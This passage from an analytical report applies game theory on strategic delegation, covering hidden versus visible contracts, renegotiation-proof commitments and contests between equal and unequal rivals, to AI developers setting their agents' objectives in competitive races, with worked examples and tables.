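In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai described situations where delegation benefits a principal even though rivals cannot see it and the principal could have played the game without a delegate. They found that the benefit depends on the probability of observation, whether the game can be repeated, and the type of delegation. Incentive delegation ties the delegate's pay to results, which resembles training an AI agent on a reward for market share. Instructive delegation gives the delegate a strategy to follow, which resembles telling an agent in its system prompt to match every price cut.

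The formula below extends the output example to show how a chance of observation affects the outcome. It is new, not a result from Fershtman and Kalai. Suppose both contracts become public with probability L before the managers choose their outputs, and otherwise each manager knows only her own contract. Everyone expects both owners to give their managers a cost discount of D, and the first owner is considering a discount of d.

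If the contracts become public, the first owner earns (30 − d − D)(30 + 2d − D)/9. This profit changes with d at a rate of (30 − 4d − D)/9.

If the incentives stay hidden, the rival makes (30 + D)/3 whatever d is. The first manager's best reply is to make 10 + d/2 − D/6, which leaves a margin of 10 − d/2 − D/6. The owner then earns (10 − D/6)² − d²/4, so raising d reduces the owner's profit at a rate of d/2.

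The owner's best choice balances the gain when the contracts are public against the loss when they are hidden:

L(30 − 4d − D)/9 = (1 − L)d/2

In equilibrium, the owner chooses the discount that everyone expects, so d equals D. Substituting and multiplying by 18 gives 60L = (9 + L)D, so the equilibrium discount is 60L/(9 + L).

| Chance that the contracts become public | Discount | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
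|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 10.22 | 97.7 |
| 50% | 3.16 | 11.05 | 87.3 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | 72 |

If the contracts had a 50% chance of becoming public, an owner that secretly dropped its discount altogether would earn 89.8 if they stayed hidden and 80.1 if they were revealed. It would average 84.9, less than the 87.3 it earns by keeping the discount.

If only one owner can delegate, the same steps give a discount of 60L/(9 − L). With a 50% chance that the contract is observed, that owner earns about 109, compared with 100 without delegation and 112.5 with a fully visible contract, so it gets nearly three quarters of the benefit of full commitment.

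Each increase in visibility intensifies competition in the output example but softens it when firms set prices. In the earlier price example, visible contracts led each owner to add a surcharge of 3, and profits rose from 484 to 504. If the contracts become public with probability L, the equilibrium surcharge is 132L/(45 − L). At a probability of 50%, the surcharge is about 1.5 and each firm earns about 494.

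This gradual change is very different from Bagwell's result, in which a rival could dismiss any surprising report as an error. A rival cannot dismiss an authentic contract, so the owner's actual choice affects the rival's behaviour with probability L, and even a small L has a small effect.

The calculation assumes that rivals can recognise an authentic contract and that both managers know whether the contracts have become public. A developer that could plant a convincing fake leak would undermine the first assumption. Rivals would then have reason to doubt real leaks too, and the problem would be closer to Bagwell's.

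### Threats that are never tested

Hidden contracts can be much more powerful when one side moves first. Suppose one firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, controls. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can either fight, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0, or make room, which gives each firm 2.

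An incumbent that plays for itself makes room, because it gets 2 by making room and 0 by fighting. The entrant expects this and enters. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, but this plan is not credible.

Suppose the incumbent hands the decision to an agent whose hidden contract rewards fighting. An entrant that believes the agent will fight stays out, and the incumbent gets 4. The incumbent gains nothing by secretly replacing the contract, because the entrant would stay out anyway and the agent never has to fight. The entrant's guess can therefore be correct even though it never sees the contract.

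Hidden incentives are better suited to a threat that an agent rarely has to carry out than to constant aggression. The secret discounts in the output example failed because they affected production every day, so an owner could gain by dropping its own discount. A contract that rewards fighting costs nothing as long as nobody enters, so the owner doesn't have the same reason to drop it.

This is consistent with Katz, because hidden contracts still add no new Nash equilibrium outcomes, but they can make credible an outcome that previously depended on an empty threat. Koçkesen and Ok proved this for a large class of games with two players, a finite number of moves and a single subgame perfect outcome. They assume that each player sees all earlier moves in the original game and that only one player can delegate. If delegation is cheap enough, that player can obtain, before subtracting the cost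 of the delegate, its payoff from any Nash equilibrium that meets two conditions: the equilibrium gives it at least its subgame perfect payoff, and the other player's strategy makes sense at every point of the game.

The result applies to firms that choose output one after the other. In the earlier example, the first firm made 15 and earned 112.5, while the second made 7.5 and earned 56.25. Suppose the second firm's owner gives the manager a hidden contract that pays only for making exactly 10, whatever the first firm does. If the first firm believes this, its best output is also 10. The second owner has no reason to change the contract, because 10 is the best reply to 10. Each firm earns 100, so the second gains 43.75 and the first loses its advantage. Total output falls from 22.5 to 20. A developer that secretly gave its agents a fixed budget could have a similar effect on a rival that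 moves first, if the rival expected it.

A more elaborate contract can reduce the first firm's output further. It could reward the manager for making 11.25 if the first firm makes 7.5, and for making enough to eliminate the margin if the first firm makes any other amount. The first firm would then rather make 7.5 and earn 84.4 than earn nothing, and the second would earn 126.6. This works only if the owner can tie the manager's reward to the first firm's output.

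Gerratana and Koçkesen studied contracts that can depend only on the agent's own action, because the principal cannot see the other side's. In their model, the agent keeps the profit and pays the principal an amount that depends on her action. In the output example, such a contract could still make the manager produce 10 every time. But it could not support the threat to wipe out the margin, because she would have to produce more when the first firm produces more, which is when extra output is worth less to her.

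Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the analysis to games in which both sides can sign contracts. Any Nash equilibrium outcome can then occur if it gives each side more than its individually rational payoff, the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to. Hidden delegation can therefore help both principals, as well as give one an advantage over the other.

Suppose one developer can share a useful tool with a rival. If it keeps the tool, each developer gets 1. If it shares the tool and the rival shares something in return, each gets 2. If the rival exploits the tool instead, the rival gets 3 and the first developer gets 0, unless the first developer retaliates, in which case both get −1. Once exploited, the first developer would not want to retaliate, because 0 is better than −1. The rival would therefore exploit the tool, so the first developer keeps it.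 But if the rival believes that the first developer's agent has a hidden incentive to retaliate, it shares something in return and both get 2. As in the entry game, the agent never has to carry out the threat, but here the threat makes both sides better off.

### Commitments that survive renegotiation

The threat in the entry game is credible only if the incumbent cannot change its agent's contract after entry. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gains 2 by making room for it, so an entrant that expects the incumbent to change the contract will enter. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, free renegotiation removes the commitment power of both visible and hidden contracts when the principal and agent have the same information.

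The cost of changing a commitment can protect it. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining example, accepting a low offer is worth only $1 to the principal. If each contract costs at least $1 to write, the principal gains nothing by replacing the tough contract after a low offer. A tough delegate can secure a high offer worth $4 more, so hiring her can still be worthwhile.

The conditions for commitment are stricter in the entry game. The incumbent gains 2 by deterring entry, but also gains 2 by giving in instead of fighting once entry has happened. Commitment therefore requires that the original contract cost less than 2 and that changing it cost at least 2. Few AI contracts would meet that condition if changing one only means rewriting a system prompt.

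Private information offers another kind of protection, which Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate with a bargaining game. Player 1 makes a low or high offer. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. Accepting a high offer reverses these amounts, and refusing either offer leaves both with nothing. Player 2 hires an agent to decide whether to accept. The agent keeps player 2's share and pays player 2 a sum of 2 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after refusing one.

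The agent accepts a high offer because she breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing. She refuses a low offer because she would lose 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by refusing, so Player 1 offers high.

If player 1 made a low offer, the agent and player 2 could both gain from a new contract in which, for instance, she pays him 0.75 and accepts the offer. But player 2 cannot see the offer, and the agent cannot prove that it was low. An agent who had received a high offer would also be glad to pay only 0.75, and if player 2 suspects this, he refuses to take less than 2. The agent would rather refuse a low offer than pay that much, so the original contract stays in place and the commitment holds.

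Private information does not always have this effect. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second game, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. If both choose player 1's favourite, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose player 2's favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 wants an agent who will choose player 2's favourite whatever player 1 does. The contract therefore makes the agent pay 2 for that choice and at least 3 for the other.

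If player 1 still chooses his own favourite, the agent stands to lose 2. She can offer player 2 a flat payment of 2.5, regardless of what she does next. Player 2 expected only 2, so he accepts without needing to know what player 1 did. The agent then matches player 1's choice and loses only 1.5. Player 1 can foresee this, so the contract does not commit anyone. In the bargaining game, by contrast, player 2 had to worry that agreeing to the request would cost him money.

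Gerratana and Koçkesen trace this line of work to Mathias Dewatripont's 1988 model of an incumbent that signs a visible contract with its union. After a potential entrant decides whether to enter, the union can propose a new contract, but by then the incumbent has private information that affects its profits. Dewatripont found that the original contract can still deter entry. In *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2012), Gerratana and Koçkesen instead assume that one party to the contract cannot observe everything that happens in the game.

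Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard (1995) asked whether a public contract can commit a firm that can secretly change it before competing. In their model, the agent learns something relevant to profits after any renegotiation and can then quit. If she stays, she and the other side's agent act at the same time. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, the public contract can have commitment value, depending on whether the actions are strategic substitutes or complements and whether one side's action helps or harms the other.

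In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen return to the entry game and study which threats survive renegotiation. The incumbent now acts for itself but has a contract with a third party, such as a lender. After signing, the incumbent learns whether its costs are low or high, but the third party does not. Suppose that after entry a low-cost incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 2 from making room, while a high-cost incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from making room. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the paper's assumption that high-cost incumbents gain more than low-cost ones by making room instead of fighting.

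A contract with a penalty of 2.5 for making room would make either kind of incumbent fight. But the third party would then never expect to collect the penalty, so if an entrant appeared, the incumbent could offer the third party 0.5 to cancel the contract, and both would gain.

A penalty of 1.5 works better. A low-cost incumbent fights, because making room would leave it with 0.5. A high-cost incumbent makes room and pays the penalty. The low-cost incumbent would pay anything under 1 to be released from the penalty, but the third party cannot tell which kind of incumbent is asking. It refuses, because accepting would mean giving up the 1.5 that a high-cost incumbent would pay. The threat to fight survives renegotiation because the high-cost incumbent, which would lose most by fighting, makes room instead.

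The entrant still loses 1 if the incumbent fights and gains 2 if it does not. The entrant stays out if the incumbent is more than two thirds likely to have low costs.

| | Nobody can change the contract | The parties can renegotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible contract | Entrant stays out | Entrant stays out if low costs are more than two thirds likely, and enters if they are less likely |
| Hidden contract | Entrant may stay out or enter | Entrant may stay out or enter if low costs are more than two thirds likely, and enters if they are less likely |

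A hidden contract can deter entry where a visible one would, but it also allows an outcome where the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. Renegotiation limits how harsh a believable threat can be. For example, if low and high costs are equally likely, the entrant earns at least 0.5 on average by entering, so no contract that survives renegotiation will keep it out.

All these cases depend on someone who can refuse a change, which an AI agent cannot do. Private information might still protect an agreement with an outsider, such as a lender that is paid if the developer abandons its announced strategy. Speed could also help, because an agent that responds to a rival within seconds may act before its developer can change its objective.

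### One outcome among several

The most serious objection to these results is that they show commitment is possible without showing that it will happen. In the entry game with a hidden contract, the entrant can stay out because it expects the incumbent to fight, or enter because it expects the incumbent not to fight. Both expectations are consistent with the theory. Koçkesen and Ok concede that, for this reason, their first result provides only limited support for strategic delegation.

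They reply that some of these expectations are more reasonable than others. Suppose hiring a delegate costs the incumbent 1, and the entrant can see whether the incumbent has hired one. Without a delegate, the incumbent gets 2. With a delegate, it gets 3 if the entrant stays out, but at most 1 if the entrant comes in. An incumbent that hires a delegate must therefore expect to deter entry, and an entrant that understands this should stay out.

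Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction, because a player uses another player's earlier choice to infer what that player intends to do next. In a standard example, a player turns down a sure payoff of 2 to play a game whose two good outcomes would give him 3 or 1. The other player should infer that he is aiming for 3.

Koçkesen and Ok build this idea into what they call a well-supported equilibrium. It restricts how a player may respond to an event that the proposed equilibrium had ruled out, such as the appearance of a delegate. If the event would happen in another sequential equilibrium, the player's beliefs and actions from then on must match at least one such equilibrium. Without this restriction, the player could treat the event as a mistake and believe almost anything about the contract. In the entry game with a hiring cost of 1, the entrant stays out in every equilibrium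 where the incumbent hires a delegate. An entrant that unexpectedly meets a delegate must therefore stay out too, so the incumbent gains by hiring one and the equilibrium without a delegate fails the test.

Koçkesen and Ok's second main result generalises this. If delegation is cheap enough and some suitable Nash equilibrium would give the principal more than its subgame perfect payoff, the principal delegates in every well-supported equilibrium and benefits from doing so. If the principal already gets the best available payoff, it never delegates. When firms choose output in sequence, the leader therefore sets its own output and the follower generally hires a manager, even though the manager's contract is hidden.

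The prediction is weaker when both sides can delegate. In earlier work that Koçkesen and Ok describe, Koçkesen found that at least one side delegates in every well-supported equilibrium. This result assumes that one of the sides could gain from an otherwise empty threat, and that no equilibrium involves a principal randomising between delegating and playing for itself.

The same reasoning can apply to simultaneous games with more than one equilibrium. For example, if two firms want to use the same technical standard but prefer different ones, each standard has its own equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok explain that when only one side can hire a delegate, and can do so cheaply, every well-supported equilibrium of such a game leads to that side's preferred outcome. This holds even if its contract is hidden, and it may not even need to hire the delegate.

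Koçkesen and Ok defend the stricter standard by arguing that nobody hires a delegate by accident, since hiring takes time and effort. This is reasonable for many human delegates, but they also report that laboratory tests of the usual forward-induction example gave mixed results. Their theorem needs a stronger requirement than the best-known version of forward induction, which cannot rule out every equilibrium without a delegate once players may randomise. Another version would be strong enough, but they think it also rules out some reasonable equilibria. They do not claim that their own standard is right for every game.

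The argument is also weaker for AI developers. A developer that already uses agents to write code and run experiments does not reveal a hidden threat by using another agent. Rivals could infer such a threat only if the developer made a visible sacrifice that made sense only if it expected them to back down.

When contracts are completely hidden, the incumbent in the entry game never does better with an agent that fights than with one that makes room, and it does worse if the entrant enters. Some game theorists would rule out the fighting contract for that reason. Koçkesen and Ok found that in their bargaining example, any chance that player 1 observes the contract, however small, answers this objection.

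The payoffs in the entry game show why, ignoring the cost of delegation. Suppose the entrant has a 10% chance of seeing the contract and stays out when it sees nothing. An incumbent with a fighting agent gets 4, while one with an accommodating agent gets an average of 3.8, because the entrant comes in whenever it sees that contract. This gives the incumbent a positive reason to choose the fighting agent. At 10%, there is still another equilibrium, in which the entrant comes in whenever it sees nothing. A fighting agent then earns the incumbent an average of only 0.4, compared with 2 for an accommodating one. But the fighting agent's average rises with the chance of a leak. Above 50% it exceeds 2, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which the entrant stays out.

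## Contests between equal and unequal rivals

When two developers compete for a patent, or for a customer who will sign with only one of them, there is no market price that extra output could lower. The contest described at the start, where a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, fits this situation better than the output example. It also gives a different result, which is that hiding the agents' contracts leaves total effort unchanged if the two rivals value the prize equally and raises it if they value it unequally.

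Most of the results below follow from one rule. If one agent acts as though winning were worth a and the other as though it were worth b, and each counts the full cost of its effort, they spend ab/(a + b) in total, and the first agent wins with probability a/(a + b). With values of 100 and 100, the total is 50 and the odds are even, as found earlier.

### Delegates who earn nothing if they lose

*Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) was motivated by lawsuits in which each litigant hires a lawyer without knowing what the other side's lawyer will earn. In the model, each principal promises its delegate a share α of the prize's value if the delegate wins. The delegates are equally able and bear the cost of their own effort, as a lawyer on a contingency fee does. Nobody can prove in court how hard a delegate worked, so a contract can reward only the result.

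Baik (2007), in *Equilibrium Contingent Compensation in Contests with Delegation*, showed that when contracts are visible, principals choose not to add a fixed fee to the reward for winning. Each principal pays nothing for a loss, which makes the difference between winning and losing as large as possible for the delegate. The result depends on the assumptions that delegates are risk-neutral and that their pay cannot be negative.

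Suppose the contracts are hidden. A delegate with a bonus of αv expects the other delegate to spend y, and no change in her own contract can affect y. Her best effort is √(αvy) − y, which leaves her with a chance of losing of √(y/(αv)). A bonus that is 1% larger therefore cuts her chance of losing by about half of 1%. If p is her chance of winning, p rises by (1 − p)/2 of a percentage point. Her principal gains a slightly better chance of keeping the rest of the prize, but pays out a little more every time she wins. The gain and the cost balance when

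(1 − α)(1 − p)/2 = αp

and solving for the share gives α = (1 − p)/(1 + p). A principal that is likely to win offers a small share, because it expects to pay the bonus and has few losses left to prevent.

Equal rivals each win half the time, so each delegate's share of the prize is 1/3. If the prize v is worth 100, each delegate competes for a bonus of 33.3 and exerts 8.3 units of effort. Total effort is 16.7, or v/6, compared with 50, or v/2, when the principals compete for themselves.

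Now suppose the prize is worth 5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog. A favourite is the contestant that values the prize more or is stronger, and here the difference is only in value. Let t be the favourite's effort divided by the underdog's. The favourite's chance of winning is then t/(1 + t), and the formula gives shares of 1/(1 + 2t) for the favourite's delegate and t/(2 + t) for the underdog's. But t must also equal the ratio of the two bonuses, since delegates spend in proportion to what they stand to win. Putting these conditions together gives

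2t³ + t² − 5t − 10 = 0

The only positive solution is t = 2. The shares are therefore 1/5 and 1/2, and the bonuses are 1 and 0.5. The favourite wins two thirds of the time, and total effort is 0.5/1.5, or 0.333. Without delegates, total effort would be 5/6, or 0.833.

The underdog promises its delegate half its prize, while the favourite promises a fifth. The underdog's delegate still works less, because half of the smaller prize is a smaller bonus than a fifth of the larger one. At any ratio above 5 to 1, the underdog promises more than half.

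### Why hiding the contracts narrows the gap

When contracts are visible, each principal must also consider how the other delegate will react to the bonus. A delegate's probability of winning, p, equals her share of the two bonuses, so a 1% larger bonus raises it by p(1 − p) percentage points. The principal's gain from this higher probability equals the expected increase in the bonus paid when (1 − α)p(1 − p) = αp, so the best share of the prize to offer as a bonus is α = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

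This formula and the hidden one agree only when p is 1/2, which is why equal rivals behave the same way whether contracts are visible or hidden. In the hidden outcome above, the favourite wins two thirds of the time. From there, a 1% larger bonus for the favourite's delegate raises the favourite's chance of winning by 0.17 of a percentage point if the contract is hidden and 0.22 if it is visible. The same increase for the underdog's delegate raises the underdog's chance by 0.33 of a point if hidden and 0.22 if visible.

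These differences come from the other delegate's reaction. When the underdog's delegate sees that the favourite's has a larger bonus, she becomes discouraged and spends less, which also helps the favourite. When the favourite's delegate sees a larger bonus on the underdog's side, she spends more to protect her lead, which offsets part of the underdog's gain from the bonus. Visible contracts therefore encourage the favourite to raise its bonus and the underdog to cut its own. Hiding the contracts removes both incentives and brings the bonuses closer together.

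In the example with values of 5 and 1, the shares are about 0.218 and 0.419 when contracts are visible. The bonuses are about 1.09 and 0.42, compared with 1 and 0.5 when contracts are hidden, so their sum hardly changes. But the contest is more lopsided, with the favourite winning 72% of the time, and this reduces effort. Total effort is about 0.303, and hiding the contracts raises it by about 10%.

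Solving Baik and Kim's equations for other values shows how the difference grows with inequality.

| Value to favourite and underdog | Total effort without delegates | With visible contracts | With hidden contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.833 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.909 | 0.351 | 0.420 |

Hiding contracts has almost no effect when rivals are moderately unequal. If one side values the prize twice as much as the other, hidden contracts raise total effort by 2%. As the favourite's value grows without bound, total effort approaches 1 with hidden contracts and 0.5 with visible ones, so hiding can at most roughly double it.

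Below a ratio of about 4.08, the favourite's delegate works less when contracts are hidden than when they are visible, and total effort rises only because the underdog's delegate works harder. Above that ratio, both delegates work harder when contracts are hidden.

### Restraint through bad incentives

Using delegates at all has the larger effect in the table. It cuts effort by more than half in every row, whether contracts are hidden or visible. *In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd, 2000) attributes this to moral hazard. The principal cannot observe the delegate's effort, so she has to give the delegate a share of the prize to make her work. A delegate who will collect only part of the prize puts in less effort than she would if she kept all of it. In Wärneryd's model, both principals prefer compulsory representation to competing in person. This result does not depend on commitment or on whether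 the contracts are visible, and it holds even if the contracts are secretly renegotiated.

The gain from using delegates depends on their use being compulsory. With a prize of 100, two principals each expect 33.3 if both use delegates and 25 if both compete for themselves. But a principal that secretly competed for itself against the other's delegate, who is spending 8.3, would spend 20.5, win 71% of the time and expect 50.6. If the other principal is already competing for itself and spending 25, hiring a delegate for a share of the prize brings in only about 15. Each principal therefore does better without a delegate whatever the other does, and both end up with 25.

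A developer whose AI agent needs no pay is like a principal that does its own work. It keeps the whole prize, and it can meter the computing power the agent uses, which removes the problem of unobserved effort. Bad incentives then no longer calm the contest. Baik and Kim's analysis would still apply to a developer that buys the work from an outside supplier, pays only for success and leaves the supplier to cover the computing bill. That may describe some commercial arrangements, but it poorly describes a laboratory running its own models on its own research.

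### Agents that need no pay

A developer may instead train its own agent, pay for all the effort itself and decide how much the agent values winning. If the prize is worth v to the developer and its agent values winning at w, the agent maximises wp − x while the developer receives vp − x. The incentive weight, w − v, can be negative. The calculation that follows is original to this report, although it uses only the standard contest.

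With hidden contracts, Katz's neutrality result applies, and each developer does best by setting w equal to v. Equal rivals spend v/2 in total, and rivals with values of 5 and 1 spend 0.833 in total, the same amounts as they would without agents.

With visible contracts, the developer has to work out how both agents will respond. Using the rule for total effort, developer i's payoff is

vᵢwᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) − wᵢ²wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)²

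Differentiating with respect to wᵢ and setting the result to zero gives

vᵢ = 2wᵢwⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)

The right-hand side is twice the total effort, so a developer gains by making its agent keener when total effort is less than half of what the prize is worth to that developer, and by making it less keen when total effort is more than half.

Equal developers both want total effort of v/2, which is also the total when incentives are hidden, so visibility does not change the intensity of the race. It can change who wins. If the prize is worth 100, total effort is 50 when both agents value winning at 100, but also when one values it at 150 and the other at 75. In the second case, the agent with the higher value wins two thirds of the time, and its developer expects 33.3 instead of 25. The other developer expects 16.7 and cannot do better by changing only its own agent. Visible contracts between equals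 can therefore lead to a struggle over which developer has the more aggressive agent, and this calculation does not determine the outcome.

Developers who value winning unequally want different levels of total effort. If winning is worth 5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog, the favourite would like total effort to be 2.5 and the underdog would like it to be 0.5. The underdog gets its way, because total effort can never exceed the value that the less keen agent puts on winning. By choosing an agent that cares little about winning, the underdog keeps the total low however keen the favourite's agent becomes. The favourite still gains from every increase in its own agent's keenness, since this improves its odds, so without some limit it would keep raising it and there would be no equilibrium.

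Suppose neither developer can make its agent value winning at more than 10, perhaps because a more extreme objective would make the agent useless for anything else. The favourite sets its agent's value at 10. The underdog's condition becomes 1 = 20w/(10 + w), so it sets w at 10/19, or about 0.526. Total effort is 10 × 0.526/10.526 = 0.5, and the favourite wins 95% of the time.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own agent. If the favourite reduced its agent's value from 10 to its own true value of 5, its expected payoff would fall from 4.28 to 4.09. If the underdog used an honest agent with a value of 1, its payoff would fall from 0.025 to 0.008. With a cap of 5, total effort would be the same and the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning. Changing the cap affects the odds but not total effort, as long as the cap is at least the favourite's true value.

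Hiding the contracts raises total effort by two thirds, from 0.5 to 0.833. In general, total effort under visible contracts is half the underdog's value, and hidden contracts multiply that amount by 2v₁/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ is the favourite's value and v₂ is the underdog's. The multiplier is 1 for equal rivals and approaches 2 when they are very unequal. Free choice of objectives makes hiding matter much more than it does in Baik and Kim's model, where hiding added only 10% for the same pair of rivals.

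### Favourites want to look fierce and underdogs want to look harmless

The pattern behind these numbers goes back to Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987), which found that a favourite who can commit to a level of effort in advance chooses more effort than it otherwise would, while an underdog who can do so chooses less.

This is because, in the earlier contest over a prize of 100, a contestant's best reply is highest when the rival spends 25. Equal rivals both spend 25, so a small change in one side's spending produces almost no response from the other. Committing to either 16 or 36 would give a payoff of 24, compared with 25 for spending 25. In *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, Possajennikov (2008) proved that commitment gains nothing between two equal contestants in a broad family of contests that includes this one.

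Unequal rivals are on opposite sides of the peak. The underdog faces more effort than it can reasonably match, so it reduces its own effort when the favourite tries harder. The favourite faces little effort, so it responds to an increase by trying harder too. Effort is therefore a strategic substitute for the underdog and a strategic complement for the favourite. This means the favourite gains from appearing fierce and the underdog gains from appearing harmless, because in each case the other side reduces its effort.

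Suppose the favourite values winning at 5 and the underdog values it at 1. If the favourite could commit to an effort first, it would choose 1, up from 0.694, and the underdog would make no effort. If the underdog could commit first, it would choose 0.05, down from 0.139, and the favourite would cut its effort from 0.694 to 0.45 in response. Total effort would be 1 when the favourite commits first and 0.5 when the underdog does. The effect of a visible commitment on the race therefore depends on who makes it, and the same is true of visible contracts.

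| Whose agent's objective is visible | Total effort with values of 5 and 1 and a cap of 10 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.833 |
| Only the favourite's | 0.909 |
| Only the underdog's | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.500 |

A developer has no reason to distort its agent's objective if that objective stays hidden, so the agent values winning as much as the developer does. If only the favourite's objective is visible, as when a strong developer publicises its agents' aggression and the weaker one says nothing, the race gets fiercer. If the underdog's objective is visible, total effort falls whether or not the favourite's objective is also visible, because the underdog can show that it is not much of a threat.

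*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment that gives some support to Dixit's prediction that favourites spend more when they move first than in a simultaneous contest. Favourites in the experiment did so, and total spending rose significantly. Underdogs often, though not always, chose the best reply.

A similar pattern can arise when the two sides delegate by choosing representatives. In *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups*, each group sends a representative instead of writing a pay contract, and the representative may care more or less about the prize than the group's median member does. The group whose median member is initially more radical sends someone even more radical than that member. This is fairly close to choosing an AI agent for its objective.

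Another early study, *Delegation in Contests*, which Baik published in 1997 with a different Kim, found nearly the reverse. By Baik's account, total effort falls when both sides delegate or when only the favourite does, but rises when only the underdog does. In that model, contracts are fixed in advance, and an important reason to hire a delegate is that the delegate is more capable. Hiring a better lawyer, for example, strengthens the underdog, which presumably makes the contest closer and raises total effort. A weaker AI developer that rents a stronger agent might intensify a race in the same way, largely regardless of the objective it gives the agent.

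### A third developer changes the result for equals

The results so far involve two contestants, and the neutral result for equals does not hold when there is a third. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, model a contest for market share between firms whose managers are paid on a mixture of profit and sales, as in the output models. Each firm's share of a market worth S equals its share of total spending on, for instance, advertising. The firm pays for the spending and gives the manager no more than she could earn elsewhere, so this is close to having an AI agent with a freely chosen objective.

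As in Fershtman and Judd's contracts, α is the weight on profit, so the manager treats each unit spent as costing only α. In the symmetric equilibrium with n equal firms and visible contracts,

α = (n² − 2n + 2)/(n(n − 1))

For two firms, this value is 1, so the owners do not distort their managers' incentives. For three firms, it is 5/6, and each manager acts as though a market worth 100 were worth 120.

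With hidden contracts, total spending would be the same as without managers, which gives the following comparison for a market worth 100.

| Number of equal firms | Total spending with hidden contracts | Total spending with visible contracts | Each firm's profit, hidden | Each firm's profit, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 80 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 75 | 90 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
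| 10 | 90 | 98.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With three or more equal firms, hiding the contracts makes the race less intense, as it does in the output example. The reply curve again explains why. In the hidden three-firm outcome, each firm spends 22.2, so its rivals together spend 44.4, well above the 25 at which its best reply peaks. Each firm is therefore in the underdog's position and would spend less if a rival spent more. When contracts are visible, every owner tries to exploit this by making its own firm more aggressive, and together they spend more and earn less than when contracts are hidden. Kräkel and Sliwka describe this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

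Dixit's result for larger fields is consistent with this. With many contestants, a contestant wants to overcommit if none of its rivals is more likely than not to win. Several frontier developers of similar strength would probably meet this condition, and visible aggression would then intensify the race. A field with one dominant developer and a few weaker ones is harder to judge, because none of these papers compares hidden and visible contracts among several unequal contestants, and the two-player result may not carry over.

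### When the highest effort nearly always wins

In the standard contest, a side that spends a quarter of the total still wins a quarter of the time. In other races, the side ahead at the finish nearly always wins, and equal rivals may then not behave alike.

Kräkel (2000), in *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments*, studied a tournament in which each firm's performance is its spending plus luck, and the better performer gets the larger sales. In one symmetric equilibrium, both owners ask their managers only to maximise profit, because neither owner can influence the other's manager. But the same game between identical firms also has asymmetric equilibria, in which one owner rewards sales and the other penalises them. The manager rewarded for sales is more aggressive, which discourages the other manager. The discouraged manager's owner accepts this because making that manager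 more aggressive would lead both managers to spend more.

In an example with quadratic costs, the aggressive firm's owner always prefers this arrangement to the symmetric one. The defensive firm's owner does too if the difference between winning and losing is large enough, because symmetric competition for a big prize becomes very expensive. This resembles the case above of agents that valued a prize of 100 at 150 and 75, except that there the passive side always lost from the asymmetry.

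At the extreme, the highest bidder is certain to win and even the losers pay what they bid. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd analysed delegation in this setting in 2004. Baik reports that, in their analysis, both buyers delegate and end up better off, and they give their delegates different contracts even when the buyers and the auction are symmetric.

The claim that visibility doesn't matter between equals holds for two rivals in a contest with a good deal of luck, provided that they settle on symmetric behaviour or that only total effort is of interest. Baik and Kim use the same luck-heavy contest throughout, and note that their model becomes computationally intractable if effort counts for less than in the standard form. It is uncertain how well this form fits AI. Bidding for a contract with a capricious customer seems to fit, but a race to be first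 past a fixed technical threshold may be closer to a tournament.

### Contests and output competition compared

The opposite answers in the literature come from different assumptions, and only some of them concern what rivals can see.

| Setting | What the contract can reward | Who pays for the effort | Response to a more aggressive rival | Effect of hiding contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing output | Profit and sales | The owner | Back down | Lower output |
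| Two firms choosing price | Profit and sales | The owner | Match | More sales at lower prices |
| Two contestants with paid delegates | Winning only | The delegate | Underdog backs down, favourite matches | No change between equals, more effort between unequals |
| Two contestants with AI agents | Any value on winning, up to a cap | The developer | Underdog backs down, favourite matches | No change in total between equals, more effort between unequals |
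| Three or more equal firms in a contest | Profit and sales | The owner | Back down | Less effort |

Whether hiding the contracts calms or intensifies the race depends on how rivals respond to aggression. In the output example, every rival backs down from aggression, so hiding the contracts calms the race. In an unequal contest between two rivals, visible contracts make the favourite more aggressive and the underdog less so. The underdog's restraint has the larger effect on total spending, because an agent has little reason to spend heavily against an opponent who is hardly trying. Hiding the contracts intensifies this contest because the underdog can no longer show its restraint, and the favourite has to prepare for a serious opponent.

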